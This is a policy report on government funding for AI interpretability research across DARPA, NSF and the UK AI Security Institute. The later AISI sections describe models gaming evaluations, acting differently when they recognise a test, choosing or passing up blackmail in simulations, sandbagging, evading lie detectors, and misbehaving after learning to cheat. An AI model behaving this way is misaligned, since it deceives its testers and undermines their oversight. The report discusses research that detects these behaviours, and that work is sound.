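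*Scaling Causal Interpretability for Predictive Diagnostics* concerns the gap between showing that a feature mattered and showing which internal mechanism caused a decision. For example, a model that screens satellite images might have a pattern of internal activity that rises whenever a picture contains an airfield. Researchers can detect the pattern with a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's activity. But as Sharkey and colleagues point out, probes detect correlations. The model might detect the airfield and still base its alert on something else. Researchers would need a controlled intervention on the pattern to determine whether it caused the alert.

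The number of such experiments grows quickly with the size of the model. Testing 1,000 components one at a time takes 1,000 interventions. Because components can also back one another up, as the name-related features in GPT-2 apparently did, researchers need to test combinations, and 1,000 components form 499,500 pairs. According to Chicago Booth's *Can We Break Open AI's Black Box*, a modern model has too many connections for anyone to trace them all, and even a complete map would not make clear why they are arranged as they are.

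DARPA also wants to know how a mechanism will behave under stress and how it changes during operation. Predicting a model's behavior is harder than explaining a past decision, but it tests understanding better because a failed prediction is easy to spot.

In *Black-Box Analysis of Long-Horizon Failures for Verifiable Accountability*, researchers cannot use the model's internals. For example, an AI agent that manages military supplies might misread a unit of measurement at step 12, save the mistake in its notes, and order ten times too much fuel at step 300. The investigator sees the order but has to find the misreading. One way is to replay the run from each step with something changed. Because the agent may act differently each time, each change must be tested repeatedly, and 20 replays for each of 300 steps would mean 6,000 runs. Replays are reliable only if the investigator can restore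 everything the agent interacted with, including live data and other people's replies.

DARPA envisions tools that would monitor a system continuously, detect failures that matter, and keep records that others can verify. Good records would save investigators much of the work of replaying what the system did. Investigators would still have to find the cause, since a failure may follow hundreds of recorded steps, only a few of which contributed to it.

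*Automated Interpretability at Scale* addresses a shortage of expert time. Specialists often have to tailor their analysis to one model and one behavior, and they cannot do this for every system the military uses. An automated system would have to explain the same decision differently to different users, such as pilots and maintenance engineers, and handle images, audio and other sensor data as well as text.

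Fluent explanations are easier to produce than to verify. DARPA warns that automation may yield "fluent but unfaithful narratives" and lead people to trust a system too much. A second model could check the explanations, but researchers would then have to measure how often the checker is wrong, and they rarely know for certain what the model being explained was doing. They can get around this by planting a known behavior in a model and testing whether the system finds it. However, a planted behavior may be easier to find than one that arose in ordinary training, so success on this test would be only partly reassuring.

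*Agentic AI Interpretability for Auditable Autonomy* shifts the focus from why a model produced a particular word to why a system took a series of actions. Much of what determines an agent's behavior lies outside the neural network. If an agent orders fuel, for example, the order might have come from the model, from a faulty database that the agent consulted, or from a note it had stored weeks earlier. A perfect account of the network would cover only the first possibility.

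DARPA suggests developing behavioral "fingerprints" that would identify common types of failure or link odd behavior to a particular part of the training process. The most direct way to confirm such a link is to retrain the model without that part and see whether the behavior disappears. Retraining a frontier model could cost more than the whole Project Venture, so teams would probably have to use smaller models or change only the last stages of training.

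The fifth challenge, *Evaluation of AI Systems for Scientific Discovery*, has the least to do with interpretability as most researchers use the word. It mainly concerns whether an AI system's scientific results are right, rather than why the system produced them. Evaluators can run code, check a proof or repeat an experiment, but they have more trouble judging whether a hypothesis is worth pursuing or a causal account is sound, especially when the system knows more than they do and confirmation could take years. DARPA proposes using automated judges to help, along with methods to test their reliability.

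### What changed in the second cycle

DARPA planned to revisit the challenges every six months. By October 2026 it had replaced the 15 challenges with a new list of nine, which GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* presents. Interpretability kept two, *Predict Emerging Failure* and *Establish Causal Accountability*. DARPA added a fourth area, AI assurance, which covers evaluating AI-made science and maintaining justified trust in a system as conditions change. AI control and adversarial robustness remained separate areas.

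The guiding question for interpretability is now whether people can detect failures early enough to act, find their causes and correct them. Much of the original causal challenge would fit under that question, as would the challenges on long runs and agents. Automated explanation for different kinds of user fits less clearly. It may remain as a way to diagnose failures, but it is no longer a goal in its own right.

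Moving the scientific challenge makes the new list more coherent, because understanding a model is neither necessary nor sufficient for getting correct results from it. Interpretability's share of the challenges fell from five in 15 (33%) to two in nine (22%), but most of that drop comes from the move. Without the scientific challenge, the original share was four in 15 (27%).

DARPA cannot have based these changes on the results of first-cycle projects, because no 12-month project could have finished by then. The changes may reflect what the universities proposed, what the companies and agencies wanted, and how AI had changed since January.

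### Awards, contributions and budget

The first cycle had closed to applications by late August 2026. At that point GovSignals listed no active Project Ventures or published outcomes, and DARPA's program page names no winners, so the public record covers only what the program intends to fund.

The companies' contributions are also unclear. In slides from August 2026, Marge lists frontier model credits, compute and operationally relevant data as inputs to the program but gives no amounts. Presumably the AI companies, which sit on a scientific advisory board, provide the credits, and government agencies provide the data. In return, the companies appear to get early software releases, access to a talent pool and, through DARPA, security clearances for their facilities. DARPA also tells them that taking part would build their credibility in national security.

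For interpretability research, the kind of model access matters as much as the amount. Credits normally pay for sending inputs to a model and receiving its outputs, which is enough to study long-run failures from the outside. A team that wants to switch off a component needs the model's weights, or at least a way to read and change its internal activity. Neither Marge nor GovSignals promises such access to the companies' own models. Without it, teams working on causal mechanisms would have to use models with public weights and hope their findings carry over to the companies' models.

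The program's public documents cap each project at $1.5 million but give no total budget. DARPA expects "several" awards a year. Ten awards at the full amount would cost $15 million, excluding compute and administration, and ten is probably more than DARPA means by "several". The awards will be spread over four areas, so interpretability may well receive less than $5 million a year in awards. By comparison, the XAI program's budget averaged about $18 million a fiscal year and went entirely to explanation.

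Neither agency's contribution is clear from these documents. DARPA's figure would most likely appear in its detailed budget justification to Congress, where the XAI program had its own entry. NSF asks for $655.23 million for AI as a whole in its *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026), the same amount as in its FY 2026 request. The request's overview of AI and other innovation priorities does not mention AI Forge.

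AI is one of the better-protected parts of that request. The administration proposed $3.96 billion for NSF, 54.7% less than Congress enacted for 2026, according to the American Educational Research Association's *President's FY 2027 Budget Request Proposes Deep Cuts to Education Research*. NSF would make about 2,100 grants, down from 5,800 in 2025, and would fund about 7% of proposals. Congress may reject the cuts. But the request came out in April, two months before DARPA approached the universities, so some of the 130 responses may reflect worry about other funding as well as enthusiasm for AI Forge.

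### Does industry neglect these problems?

DARPA justifies the program by arguing that these problems have no immediate commercial payoff, so private industry leaves them "underfunded and under-explored". Marge's slides make the stronger claim that the "market will not solve this organically." DARPA offers no spending figures to support its argument and has an obvious interest in making it. The companies that helped choose the challenges would also benefit if the government paid for research they would otherwise have to fund.

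Companies also support work on these problems, so the claim is wrong if taken broadly. The company Martian has offered a $1 million prize for interpretability research. The *Martian Interpretability Challenge* describes problems that overlap heavily with DARPA's: too much correlation and too little causal explanation, results that do not generalize, and methods that do not scale to frontier models. Industry researchers also helped Sharkey and colleagues compile their review of open problems, which discusses many of the same issues. And any company that sells AI agents has a commercial reason to find out why the agents fail after hundreds of steps, because customers will want an explanation.

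Martian focused its prize on models that write code, partly because code is easy to test and trace. A military operator, by contrast, may be unable to test an AI system's judgment about an enemy's intentions until it is too late. If companies develop interpretability methods mainly for cases where they can check the answers, other funders may have to pay for research on the rest.

The claim is more convincing for black-box analysis. An AI company can examine the internals of its own models, so it has less reason to develop methods for people who cannot. A military buyer may lack that access and still have to explain to an investigator why a system it did not build failed. The buyer may also want evidence that does not depend on the seller's word, and few sellers will volunteer to pay for tools that could prove them at fault.

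DARPA could also defend the program with the standard economic case for public funding, which is that companies underinvest in research when competitors share the benefit. That case fits AI Forge's open-source rule better than DARPA's own argument that the research lacks commercial value, since publishing a method lets competitors use it. DARPA also hopes that companies will adopt the results, which they would have little reason to do if the results were worth nothing to them.

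DARPA's CLARA program also addresses explainability, which industry has neglected. It seeks to combine machine learning with automated reasoning in systems whose logic people can follow, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA seeks high-assurance artificial intelligence proposals under CLARA program*. CLARA aims to build systems that are explainable from the start, whereas AI Forge has to deal with the models that companies already sell.

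### Whether 12 months is enough

DARPA chose short projects because AI changes quickly. In his slides, Marge contrasts "multi-year, rigid government procurement" with AI Forge's six-month cycles, in which DARPA issues a new set of challenges while earlier projects are still running. Language models overtook some of the XAI program's methods, which shows the risk of moving slowly.

A year of funding would not have covered even the first phase of the same program, which lasted 18 months. If Oregon State's funding had ended after its first study, the team would not have developed the review procedure that produced its best evidence.

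Hiring also takes up part of the year. A university that wins an award may need several months to hire a postdoctoral researcher, and a doctoral student needs funding for much longer than 12 months. The schedule therefore favors groups that already have the people, the software and some preliminary results. This may be what DARPA wants from a program meant to move fast, but it works against the aim of bringing new talent into the field.

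Some of the work can be done in a year. A team could take a causal method that works on a small model and test it on a larger one, or build a benchmark of agent failures with known causes. Building a recorder that keeps verifiable logs of an agent's actions is mostly an engineering project. DARPA's larger ambition, a "broadly applicable causal science of model behavior", will take longer than 12 months, and one year's results could be misleading. A diagnostic tool might predict failures in the model used to develop it but miss those in the next version.

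Checking for this means testing the tool again when the next version comes out. The rules GovSignals has published do not describe a renewal or a second stage of funding. Universities that are not selected can submit revised ideas in later cycles if those ideas match the challenges listed at the time. A selected team that wants to continue may face the same condition, and the list can change a lot in a few months, as it did when the interpretability challenges were cut from five to two.

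## The National Science Foundation and shared access to large models

NSF co-leads AI Forge, which funds 12-month projects, and has also paid for equipment that many projects can use. In 2024 it announced a $9 million grant for the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service at Northeastern University in Boston that lets researchers run experiments inside large language models over the internet. NSF also funds interpretability through ordinary grants to university researchers. It invited interpretability work in a $20 million program on AI safety, but very little of that money appears to have gone to such work.

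### Why university groups study small models

A researcher who wants to switch off part of a model needs its weights and enough hardware to run it. The leading AI companies keep their weights secret. Other developers publish theirs, and the main obstacle to studying these "open-weight" models is hardware.

Each weight usually takes two bytes of memory. A model with 70 billion weights therefore needs about 140 gigabytes, which fits on two high-end GPUs (the processors that run most AI) with 80 gigabytes each. Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model Meta released in 2024, needs about 810 gigabytes, or at least eleven of the same GPUs, not counting the memory for the experiment itself. A typical server holds eight, so the researcher has to split the model across machines and adapt the experiment to the split.

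In *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) examined 184 interpretability papers to see which models researchers used. Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% studied models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing earns 25%. Much better open-weight models were available for part of that time, so the team concluded that engineering and infrastructure were probably holding researchers back. Some researchers may have preferred small models because they are cheaper to test and easier to understand.

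Researchers can't use small models to study behavior that appears only in large ones. *vLLM-Lens* (2026), which introduces a UK government software tool for interpretability, cites a recent example. Researchers found that GLM-5, with about 750 billion parameters, gamed its evaluations, and that Kimi K2.5, with a trillion, showed awareness of being evaluated. They did not find the same behavior in smaller models.

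AI companies dealt with this problem earlier for their own staff. By 2021 Anthropic had an internal system called Garçon, which let its researchers inspect and change large models on a remote cluster. University researchers had no comparable shared system.

### How a remote experiment works

Researchers write their experiments with NNsight, a free software library that the NDIF team developed. One of the team's examples uses Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, and the prompt "The truth is the". The researcher sets three neurons in one layer to a high value. This reverses the meaning of the model's output, for example from "truth" to "lie". The same experiment can run on the researcher's own computer or on NDIF:

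1. The researcher describes the change in a few lines of code, marks which results to keep and switches on remote execution.
2. NNsight turns the code into an "intervention graph", a list of the operations and the points where each one reads from the model or writes to it.
3. The researcher's computer sends the graph to NDIF.
4. NDIF's server, which has the model in memory, runs the prompt and carries out the researcher's operations at the chosen points.
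5. The server sends back only the results that the researcher marked.

The graph must follow the order in which the model computes. Within one run, a researcher can use a value from layer 10 to change layer 20, but not the reverse, because layer 10 has finished by the time layer 20 begins.

Describing experiments in this restricted form also lets many people share one copy of a model. Each change applies to a single run and does not alter the stored weights, so one user's experiment cannot affect another's. Garçon lets researchers run any code, which is more flexible but requires a separate copy of the model for each researcher.

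Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared NDIF with a dedicated machine, using models of up to 66 billion parameters. On the dedicated machine, loading time grew almost in proportion to model size. On NDIF it was negligible because the models were already loaded. Sending the experiment over the network added a roughly constant delay, but remote execution was still faster overall for models with 3 billion parameters or more. The advantage would shrink for someone who loads a model once and runs hundreds of experiments on it.

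NNsight has weaknesses on very large models. *vLLM-Lens* reports that NNsight's intervention graphs were hard to debug and that attempts to run the paper's tests across several machines with NNsight's high-speed version failed. The paper's tool was 10.6 times faster than NNsight at recording internal activity from a 30-billion-parameter model on one GPU. However, the tool had been tuned on the cluster used for the comparison, the paper did not test NDIF's remote service, and a version of NNsight then in development matched the tool's speed on one GPU. The tool also supports fewer kinds of experiment than NNsight.

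### What the grant has paid for

The award runs from May 1, 2024 to April 30, 2028, according to HigherGov's *National Deep Inference Fabric for Very Large Language Models*, a copy of the federal award record. NSF initially committed $1.6 million and had raised the total to $6.2 million by August 2025. If it still planned to provide the full $9 million, it had about $2.8 million left to commit.

NDIF runs at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, on a cluster that NSF also supports. NDIF's *Cracking open AI's black box* lists 32 GPUs, with eight H200s in one machine and four older A40s in each of six others. The H200s have about 1,100 gigabytes of memory in total, which is enough to hold Llama 3.1 405B, but not to hold DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, at the same time. NDIF offers both models but labels them "warm" and two smaller Llama models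 "hot", which presumably means that the large ones have to be loaded before use. In autumn 2025, NDIF recruited users for a pilot of on-demand loading, which aimed to let them run any model from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models (NDIF 2025).

The largest open-weight models have since become too large for this hardware. The newsletter Latent Space (2026) reported the July 2026 release of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, the model would take up 1,400 gigabytes, more than NDIF's H200s can hold. NDIF has given almost any US researcher access to models as large as the typical leading open model of 2024 and early 2025, but it would need more or newer hardware to host the largest ones now.

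The service is free. Anyone can use NNsight on their own machines, but only educational and research users with a US affiliation or collaborator can use the NSF-funded hardware, according to NDIF's *The Fabric*. People who don't write code can run some experiments in a web browser. The project also trains researchers and students through a network of 63 universities and colleges.

By mid-2026 NDIF counted more than 110 published papers and 1,200 members of its online community. The paper count includes work that used NNsight, which runs without NDIF's servers, so it does not show how many studies needed the shared hardware. The number that needed it matters more for judging the grant, because a software library alone would have cost much less.

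*NDIF*, a 2026 conference abstract from the project, gives three examples of research topics: how models represent the same concept in different languages, how they keep track of what people believe, and how they process sentences. These are mostly questions about language and cognition, which fit NSF's purpose of supporting basic science. Some may turn out to matter for safety, but the topics are not closely related to the failures that DARPA wants to diagnose.

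### Safe Learning-Enabled Systems

In February 2023 NSF invited proposals for research on AI systems that are safe "with high levels of confidence". It planned to award $10 million in each of two years under the call, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023). Projects could receive up to $800,000 over three years, or up to $1.5 million over four if they included experiments on a working system.

NSF ran the program with two private funders, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to NSF, a quarter of the planned total, for NSF to pass on to the research projects. Open Philanthropy's staff could not take part in proposals. Such an arrangement lets a philanthropy use NSF's system for reviewing proposals and reach researchers who might never have applied to a funder concerned with advanced AI, but the philanthropy has to accept a program that reflects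 NSF's priorities as well as its own.

According to the call, making a system safe might sometimes require researchers to reverse-engineer a trained model's internal logic to find unexpected behavior that testing from the outside would miss. That is a fair description of mechanistic interpretability. But when NSF announced the first round, worth $10.9 million, it described none of the 11 projects as interpretability research. The projects included a monitor for robots and self-driving cars, stress tests for autonomous vehicles, and safer control of power systems.

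*Improving the safety of LLM foundation models* (Adams, 2024) describes an $800,000 second-round award at the University of Illinois. The project measures the safety of language models from their outputs, for instance by checking whether a model gives consistent answers. Even if two of the nine or so awards planned for the second round went to interpretability, interpretability's share across both rounds would be only about 10%.

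The competition's rules probably had much to do with this. Every proposal had to define safety precisely and explain how the team would show that a complete system met the definition. Interpretability researchers can rarely promise anything as definite as a control engineer's proof that a drone will stay below a certain height, because finding one harmful mechanism in a network does not rule out others.

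The call therefore attracted people who already worked with guarantees. *Science of Safe AI* (Alur, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) reports that most of the researchers the call funded came from control theory, formal methods (mathematical proof about software) or the study of systems that combine computers with physical machinery. Alur organized a workshop in February 2025 to bring them together with specialists in language models and machine learning theory. Some participants argued that a model that reaches a correct answer for the wrong reasons should count as unsafe. A future program that adopted this definition would give interpretability a much larger role, since outputs alone often cannot reveal a model's reasons.

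### Individual grants and donated compute

NSF also funds individual researchers directly. Ziyu Yao, a computer scientist who attended the workshop, won $674,100 over five years to study how language models write code, according to George Mason University's *NSF CAREER award allows researcher to look under AI’s hood* (2026). Yao wants to learn how models apply the rules of a programming language and retrieve learned information, and to use AI to automate much of the experimental work. The project may also help show whether understanding a model makes it possible to build a better one.

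The award averages about $135,000 a year, including the university's overhead. That might support a doctoral student and some of Yao's time, but not the hardware for a very large model. Grants of this size are much more useful when a service like NDIF runs the models or a separate grant provides the compute.

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a pilot that NSF has led since early 2024, is one source of such compute. The Center for AI Policy's *A Potential Force-Multiplier for AI Research Investments* (2025) puts federal funding for the pilot at $30 million. Microsoft contributed $20 million in cloud credits, Nvidia gave $30 million in support, mostly computing time, and OpenAI offered up to $1 million in credits for its models. The companies' contributions total up to $51 million at face value, though they may have cost them less.

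For interpretability research, the cloud credits are more useful than OpenAI's, because a researcher can use them to rent GPUs, load an open-weight model and change its internals. The pilot serves many fields, and only part of it supports research on explanation. Its first group of projects included one at Drexel University that uses brain-inspired algorithms to make language models more transparent, according to the Drexel Magazine article *Matthew Stamm and Edward Kim*. NDIF lists NAIRR as a supporter.

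The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, wants Congress to make the resource permanent and the government to prioritize explainability within it. The group argues that AI companies could improve explainability but put products first, and that universities have the right incentives but too few GPUs. It overlooks the companies' own interpretability teams, but it is right that universities are short of hardware.

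### Budget cuts in 2025 and 2026

All of this depends on NSF, whose budget the administration has tried to cut. For fiscal 2026, the administration asked Congress for about $3.9 billion, less than half the previous year's budget. Congress instead enacted about $8.7 billion, a figure inferred from the American Educational Research Association's analysis of the 2027 request. In that request, the administration again proposed cutting NSF by more than half.

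AI largely avoided cuts in both requests, but the 2026 request would have reduced AI funding in the computer science directorate, which funds NDIF and ran Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. Interpretability research could therefore have lost funding even if total AI funding had held steady.

NSF also canceled more than a thousand existing grants in spring 2025, many of them on diversity or misinformation. NDIF kept its award, which HigherGov still listed as ongoing that August, with most of the money committed. NSF was still funding new work in mechanistic interpretability in July 2026, when Yao's award was announced.

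New projects are at greater risk than existing ones. If NSF funded only 7% of proposals, as it expected under the 2027 request, a researcher with average chances would have to write about 14 for each one funded. Some researchers would presumably turn to AI Forge or private funders, or leave for companies. NDIF's award ends in April 2028. A research group can finish a paper after its grant runs out, but NDIF is a shared service and would still have to pay for staff and processors to keep running.

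### Models that remain closed

Even with more hardware, NDIF could not provide access to the internals of closed models such as Claude or ChatGPT, because the companies control the weights. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues argue that these companies could open their models to research without releasing the weights. A company would run the software on its own servers, accept intervention graphs from approved researchers and return the results.

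The companies would have reason to hesitate, because a researcher who can switch off any component could switch off the ones that make a model refuse dangerous requests. The results might also reveal something about how the company built the model. A company could reduce these risks by vetting researchers, limiting what they may extract and recording every experiment. Each restriction would rule out some legitimate research, but even a narrow service would allow experiments that outsiders cannot do now.

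Neither NAIRR nor AI Forge clearly offers such a service, so university researchers mostly work on open-weight models. According to George Mason University, these models increasingly compete with commercial systems, which makes them better substitutes than they were a few years ago.

Researchers can strengthen the case that a finding will carry over to closed models by replicating it on models from several developers. If they can use the same method to find the cause of a failure in Llama, DeepSeek and Kimi models, it is more likely to work on a closed one. Confirming that would still require someone with access to the closed model's internals, usually an employee of the company that built it.

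## Government programs in Britain, the European Union and China

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) employs interpretability researchers and gives grants to researchers elsewhere. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), has more than 100 technical staff and tests advanced AI models for the government. It also leads the Alignment Project, which announced its first 60 grants in February 2026 from a fund of £27 million ($36 million). The European Union funds some interpretability research through the European Research Council, and China's National Natural Science Foundation has a major research plan on explainable and generalizable AI methods. The budget figures below are for Britain only.

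### What Britain spends

DSIT allocated £66 million to AISI for the financial year 2025/26 and planned £60 million a year for the next four years. In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million for AISI's testing, research and work on technical standards, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). If the new money covers the same four years, AISI will have 50% more than DSIT had planned for that period.

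The Hürriyet Daily News article *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converted the £120 million to $161 million. In February 2026, GovConExec, a news outlet for US government contractors, put the Alignment Project's £27 million at more than $36.3 million. Both figures imply a rate of about $1.34 to the pound, which the other conversions also use.

| Funding | Period | Pounds | Dollars | What it covers |
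|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI budget | 2025/26 | £66 million | $88 million | All of AISI's work |
| AISI planned budget | 2026/27 to 2029/30 | £240 million | $322 million | All of AISI's work |
| Extra money for AISI | Announced October 2026 | £120 million | $161 million | Testing, research and standards |
| Alignment Project | First round, 2025–2026 | £27 million | $36 million | Research on AI alignment |
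| AISI Challenge Fund | Launched March 2025 | £5 million | $7 million | Research on AI security and safety |
| UKRI funding for AI | 2026 to 2030 | £1.6 billion | $2.1 billion | AI in general |

None of these figures is for interpretability alone. UKRI, Britain's main public research funder, names explainable AI as one area in its first AI strategy, but the £1.6 billion is for AI as a whole. The rows also overlap, because UKRI is one of the Alignment Project's backers and AISI's contribution to the project presumably comes out of AISI's budget.

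AISI's smaller grant programs had other priorities. The Challenge Fund totals £5 million, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. AISI's *Grants* lists awards of £50,000 to £200,000 ($67,000 to $268,000) per project, mainly for problems such as cyberattacks and the misuse of AI. An interpretability project could qualify, because the fund also accepts other topics relevant to safe AI. The fund normally pays monthly in arrears, so a university or nonprofit has to cover salaries until the money arrives. An earlier program supports 20 projects on the risks of using AI in systems such as financial markets and energy grids.

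### Interpretability as a check on safety tests

AISI tests models, and its interpretability researchers help find out whether the tests can be trusted. A model that recognizes a safety test may behave better during it than in ordinary use. The Model Transparency team, led by Joseph Bloom, studies this problem, as well as written reasoning that does not reflect how a model reached its answer and changes in model design that make oversight harder.

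A 2026 AISI job advertisement, *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, lists probes, sparse autoencoders and activation oracles among the team's methods. Activation oracles are language models that answer questions about another model's internal activity.

A model in a simulated company may pass up an opportunity to blackmail someone because it treats the situation as a test. To check, researchers can look for a pattern of internal activity that appears when the model does this, suppress the pattern, and run the simulation again. If the model then resorts to blackmail more often, the first result made it look safer than it was. Suppressing the pattern could also have disrupted something unrelated, so the researchers would need to try random changes of the same size for comparison. The team has replicated Anthropic's version of this method on GLM-5, the open-weight model that gamed its evaluations.

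AISI's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* reports that methods that look inside a model were more promising for detecting deliberate underperformance than methods that use only its outputs, but were also fragile. AISI adds that the promising methods need deeper access than companies often give outside evaluators.

AISI has better access to frontier models than most university groups. It offers recruits the chance to work with several of these models before release, and it can read reasoning traces (the text a model writes before its answer) from more than one company. It does not list access to the weights of closed models among these benefits. Like university researchers, the team uses open-weight models for experiments that switch off components.

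Some of the team's work also helps outside researchers. Satvik Golechha, Sid Black and Bloom reproduced an Anthropic finding that models can misbehave in other ways after learning to cheat on their training tasks. They published the code, data and trained models, so anyone with enough hardware can examine a misaligned model's internals. AISI staff also wrote vLLM-Lens, the interpretability tool that ran faster than NNsight on a single GPU.

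AISI expected to pay most of the team's hires £85,000 to £95,000 a year ($114,000 to $127,000). About half of that is a technical allowance on top of a base salary of £44,195. The employer's pension contribution brings the cost per person to between £98,000 and £108,000 ($131,000 to $145,000), before payroll taxes, office space and compute. Ten people would therefore cost about £1 million ($1.3 million), and thirty would cost about 5% of AISI's 2025/26 budget. Compute could add a great deal, especially for work on the largest open models.

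### What AISI asked outside researchers to solve

Interpretability is one of the research areas in the Alignment Project. AISI's *Interpretability* describes the area's problems to applicants and separates questions researchers have begun to study from those on which AISI knows of no earlier work.

One problem is detecting lies. A simple lie detector is a probe trained on true and false statements, but it may learn to detect falsehood rather than deception. A model can write false dialogue for a villain without trying to deceive the user, and it can mislead the user with carefully chosen facts. AISI therefore wants to know whether researchers can separate a model's intention to deceive from its judgment of what is true. They would also need to separate the model's own beliefs from its beliefs about what the user thinks.

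AISI also asks whether all of a model's lies depend on a common mechanism. If they do, the model could not easily evade a detector aimed at that mechanism. Otherwise, researchers might need a new detector for each way of lying, and success on current models would be weak evidence that detectors will work on future ones.

Training a model against a lie detector could make the detector useless. If a developer penalizes every answer the detector flags, the model can avoid the penalty by becoming honest or by lying in ways the detector misses. A developer could also train against the detector by accident, if its outputs leak into the training data. AISI suggests combining probes with interrogation. Questioning would get the model to commit to a specific claim, and a probe might reveal a lie even if the answer was convincing.

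AISI also wants methods that will keep working as models change. Researchers usually interpret a sparse autoencoder's features by looking at the words that activate them. A model that did much of its reasoning without writing it down would leave fewer words to examine. Very capable models may also use concepts that people do not have. AISI proposes testing current methods on superhuman chess programs and biological models to see whether the methods can still produce something useful.

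Sparse autoencoders have known flaws. Training rewards them for using few features at a time, which can leave gaps in what a feature detects. For example, a feature that seems to represent animals might not respond to dogs because a separate dog feature already covers them, so a monitor that relied on the animal feature would miss dogs. AISI is also looking for cheaper ways to train these tools.

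Other questions concern changing a model's internal activity while it runs. Testers might edit its internal representations so that it no longer represents the situation as a test, or steer it toward showing hidden abilities. AISI acknowledges that no such method is yet a reliable, central technique. A related problem is finding the situations in which a model would behave maliciously. Researchers could start from an internal pattern associated with bad behavior and search for a prompt that activates it. Developers could then train the model on more realistic examples of situations it will face in use.

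The questions in the Alignment Project's interpretability agenda overlap with DARPA's interest in causes and failures, but most of them concern whether a model is deceiving the people who test it. They have little to do with explaining a decision to a loan applicant or a drone operator, so even a good project on explanations for ordinary users would have been a poor fit.

### How the Alignment Project chose its grants

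The project opened on July 30, 2025, and applicants had until September 10 to apply, according to AISI's *How to apply*. More than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI assessed their relevance, feasibility, originality, practical value and teams, and shortlisted 101, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Its staff then helped the shortlisted applicants improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals and chose 60, from eight countries.

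At most 7.5% of applicants won a grant, but about 59% of those on the shortlist did. The first stage therefore eliminated most applicants, before they had received any help with their proposals. This saved hundreds of teams from writing full proposals that would have failed, but it also meant that applicants with unfamiliar ideas had to explain them in a short initial application.

Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million ($67,000 to $1.34 million), according to AISI's *The Alignment Project*. If the whole £27 million went to the 60 projects, the average was £450,000 ($603,000). Amazon Web Services (AWS) offered up to £5 million ($6.7 million) in cloud credits when the project launched with over £15 million ($20 million), according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. It is unclear whether the £15 million and £27 million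 totals include these credits. If the £27 million includes the full £5 million, the average cash grant was about £367,000 ($491,000).

The project's future is uncertain. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, from February 2026, promised a second round that summer. By August, AISI considered a similar program unlikely in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. October's extra £120 million could pay for another round, but the Treasury did not earmark any of it for alignment grants. A university group considering a multi-year hire would have good reason to worry about the gap between rounds.

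### The companies and foundations behind the fund

The project began with nine backers besides AISI, including Canada's AI safety institute, two British public research funders, Anthropic, AWS and Schmidt Sciences. OpenAI, Microsoft, Australia's AI safety institute and three private or philanthropic funders had joined by February 2026, when new contributions added £12 million ($16 million).

Manifund found no breakdown of contributions by backer, but some amounts are public. OpenAI gave £5.6 million ($7.5 million), about 21% of the fund and nearly half of the new money. If the total includes AWS's credits, OpenAI and AWS together contributed up to 39% of the fund. Anthropic and Microsoft also contributed, so AI and cloud companies may have provided a large part of the money, although the fund looks at first like a government one.

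The companies can benefit from better alignment methods without paying for all the research themselves. They may have reason to prefer some findings to others, since a good lie detector could expose problems in their own products. AISI runs the selection, so no company chooses the winners on its own, but this safeguard is imperfect because AISI depends on the companies' cooperation to test their unreleased models.

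Academic ties raise a similar issue. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, sits on the project's advisory board and founded LawZero, a nonprofit that received one of the grants. Advisory board members may not have helped choose the recipients, and some overlap is hard to avoid in a small field. AISI's award announcement describes the review process but does not explain how the project handled such ties.

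### Which awards involve interpretability

The 60 projects cover mathematics, learning theory, economics, cognitive science and other fields. The three that AISI describes in its announcement show that the £27 million is only loosely connected with interpretability.

LawZero is building an AI system called Scientist AI, in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The components communicate in ordinary language so that people can inspect their reasoning. This is better than asking a finished model to explain itself, because the messages are part of how the system reaches its answer. If someone changes a message, the checker's response may change too. But each component is a neural network, and the messages do not reveal its inner workings. A component could also interpret a plain-looking message differently from a human reader.

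At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are studying a training method whose behavior follows a known probability distribution. They hope it will let developers predict what kind of model a training run will produce. That would help explain how a model came to be the way it is, but not what caused a particular output. The third project, led by the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, uses theories of incentives and information to design rules for AI systems, including what they should remember or forget. This work is useful to alignment research but not interpretability in the usual sense.

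A fourth award went to Sahar Abdelnabi, Maksym Andriushchenko and Jonas Geiping at the ELLIS Institute (2026) in Tübingen, Germany. It pays for five full-time researchers for two years to study how models detect that they are being tested. Research by two of the recipients had already influenced AISI's questions. AISI's interpretability agenda cites earlier work by Abdelnabi on changing a model's internal representation of test awareness, and by Geiping on models that reason without words.

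The ELLIS grant covers ten researcher-years. If the grant is the project's maximum of £1 million, each researcher-year would cost £100,000 ($134,000), about what AISI pays for one of its own staff at the usual level. A smaller grant would make the German team cheaper. AISI may therefore save little money by using grants instead of hiring, but grants let it reach people who would not move to Britain or join the British civil service.

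### Researchers who also give grants

DARPA relied on outside teams for the research in its XAI program, whereas AISI's staff run experiments themselves. This experience helps them evaluate grant proposals. A researcher who has tried to detect deception with a probe can tell which claims in a proposal are plausible and which obstacles the applicant has overlooked. AISI also offers grant recipients a staff researcher to discuss ideas with during the project, which may be as useful as the compute to a mathematician or economist new to AI.

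Because AISI has its own researchers, it can use much of the interpretability research it asks for. If a university team develops a better way to tell whether a model recognizes that it is being tested, AISI can try the method on open models, adapt it to its own evaluations and tell the companies what it found. DARPA, by contrast, published its XAI teams' software for others to adopt, and there is little evidence that military users did.

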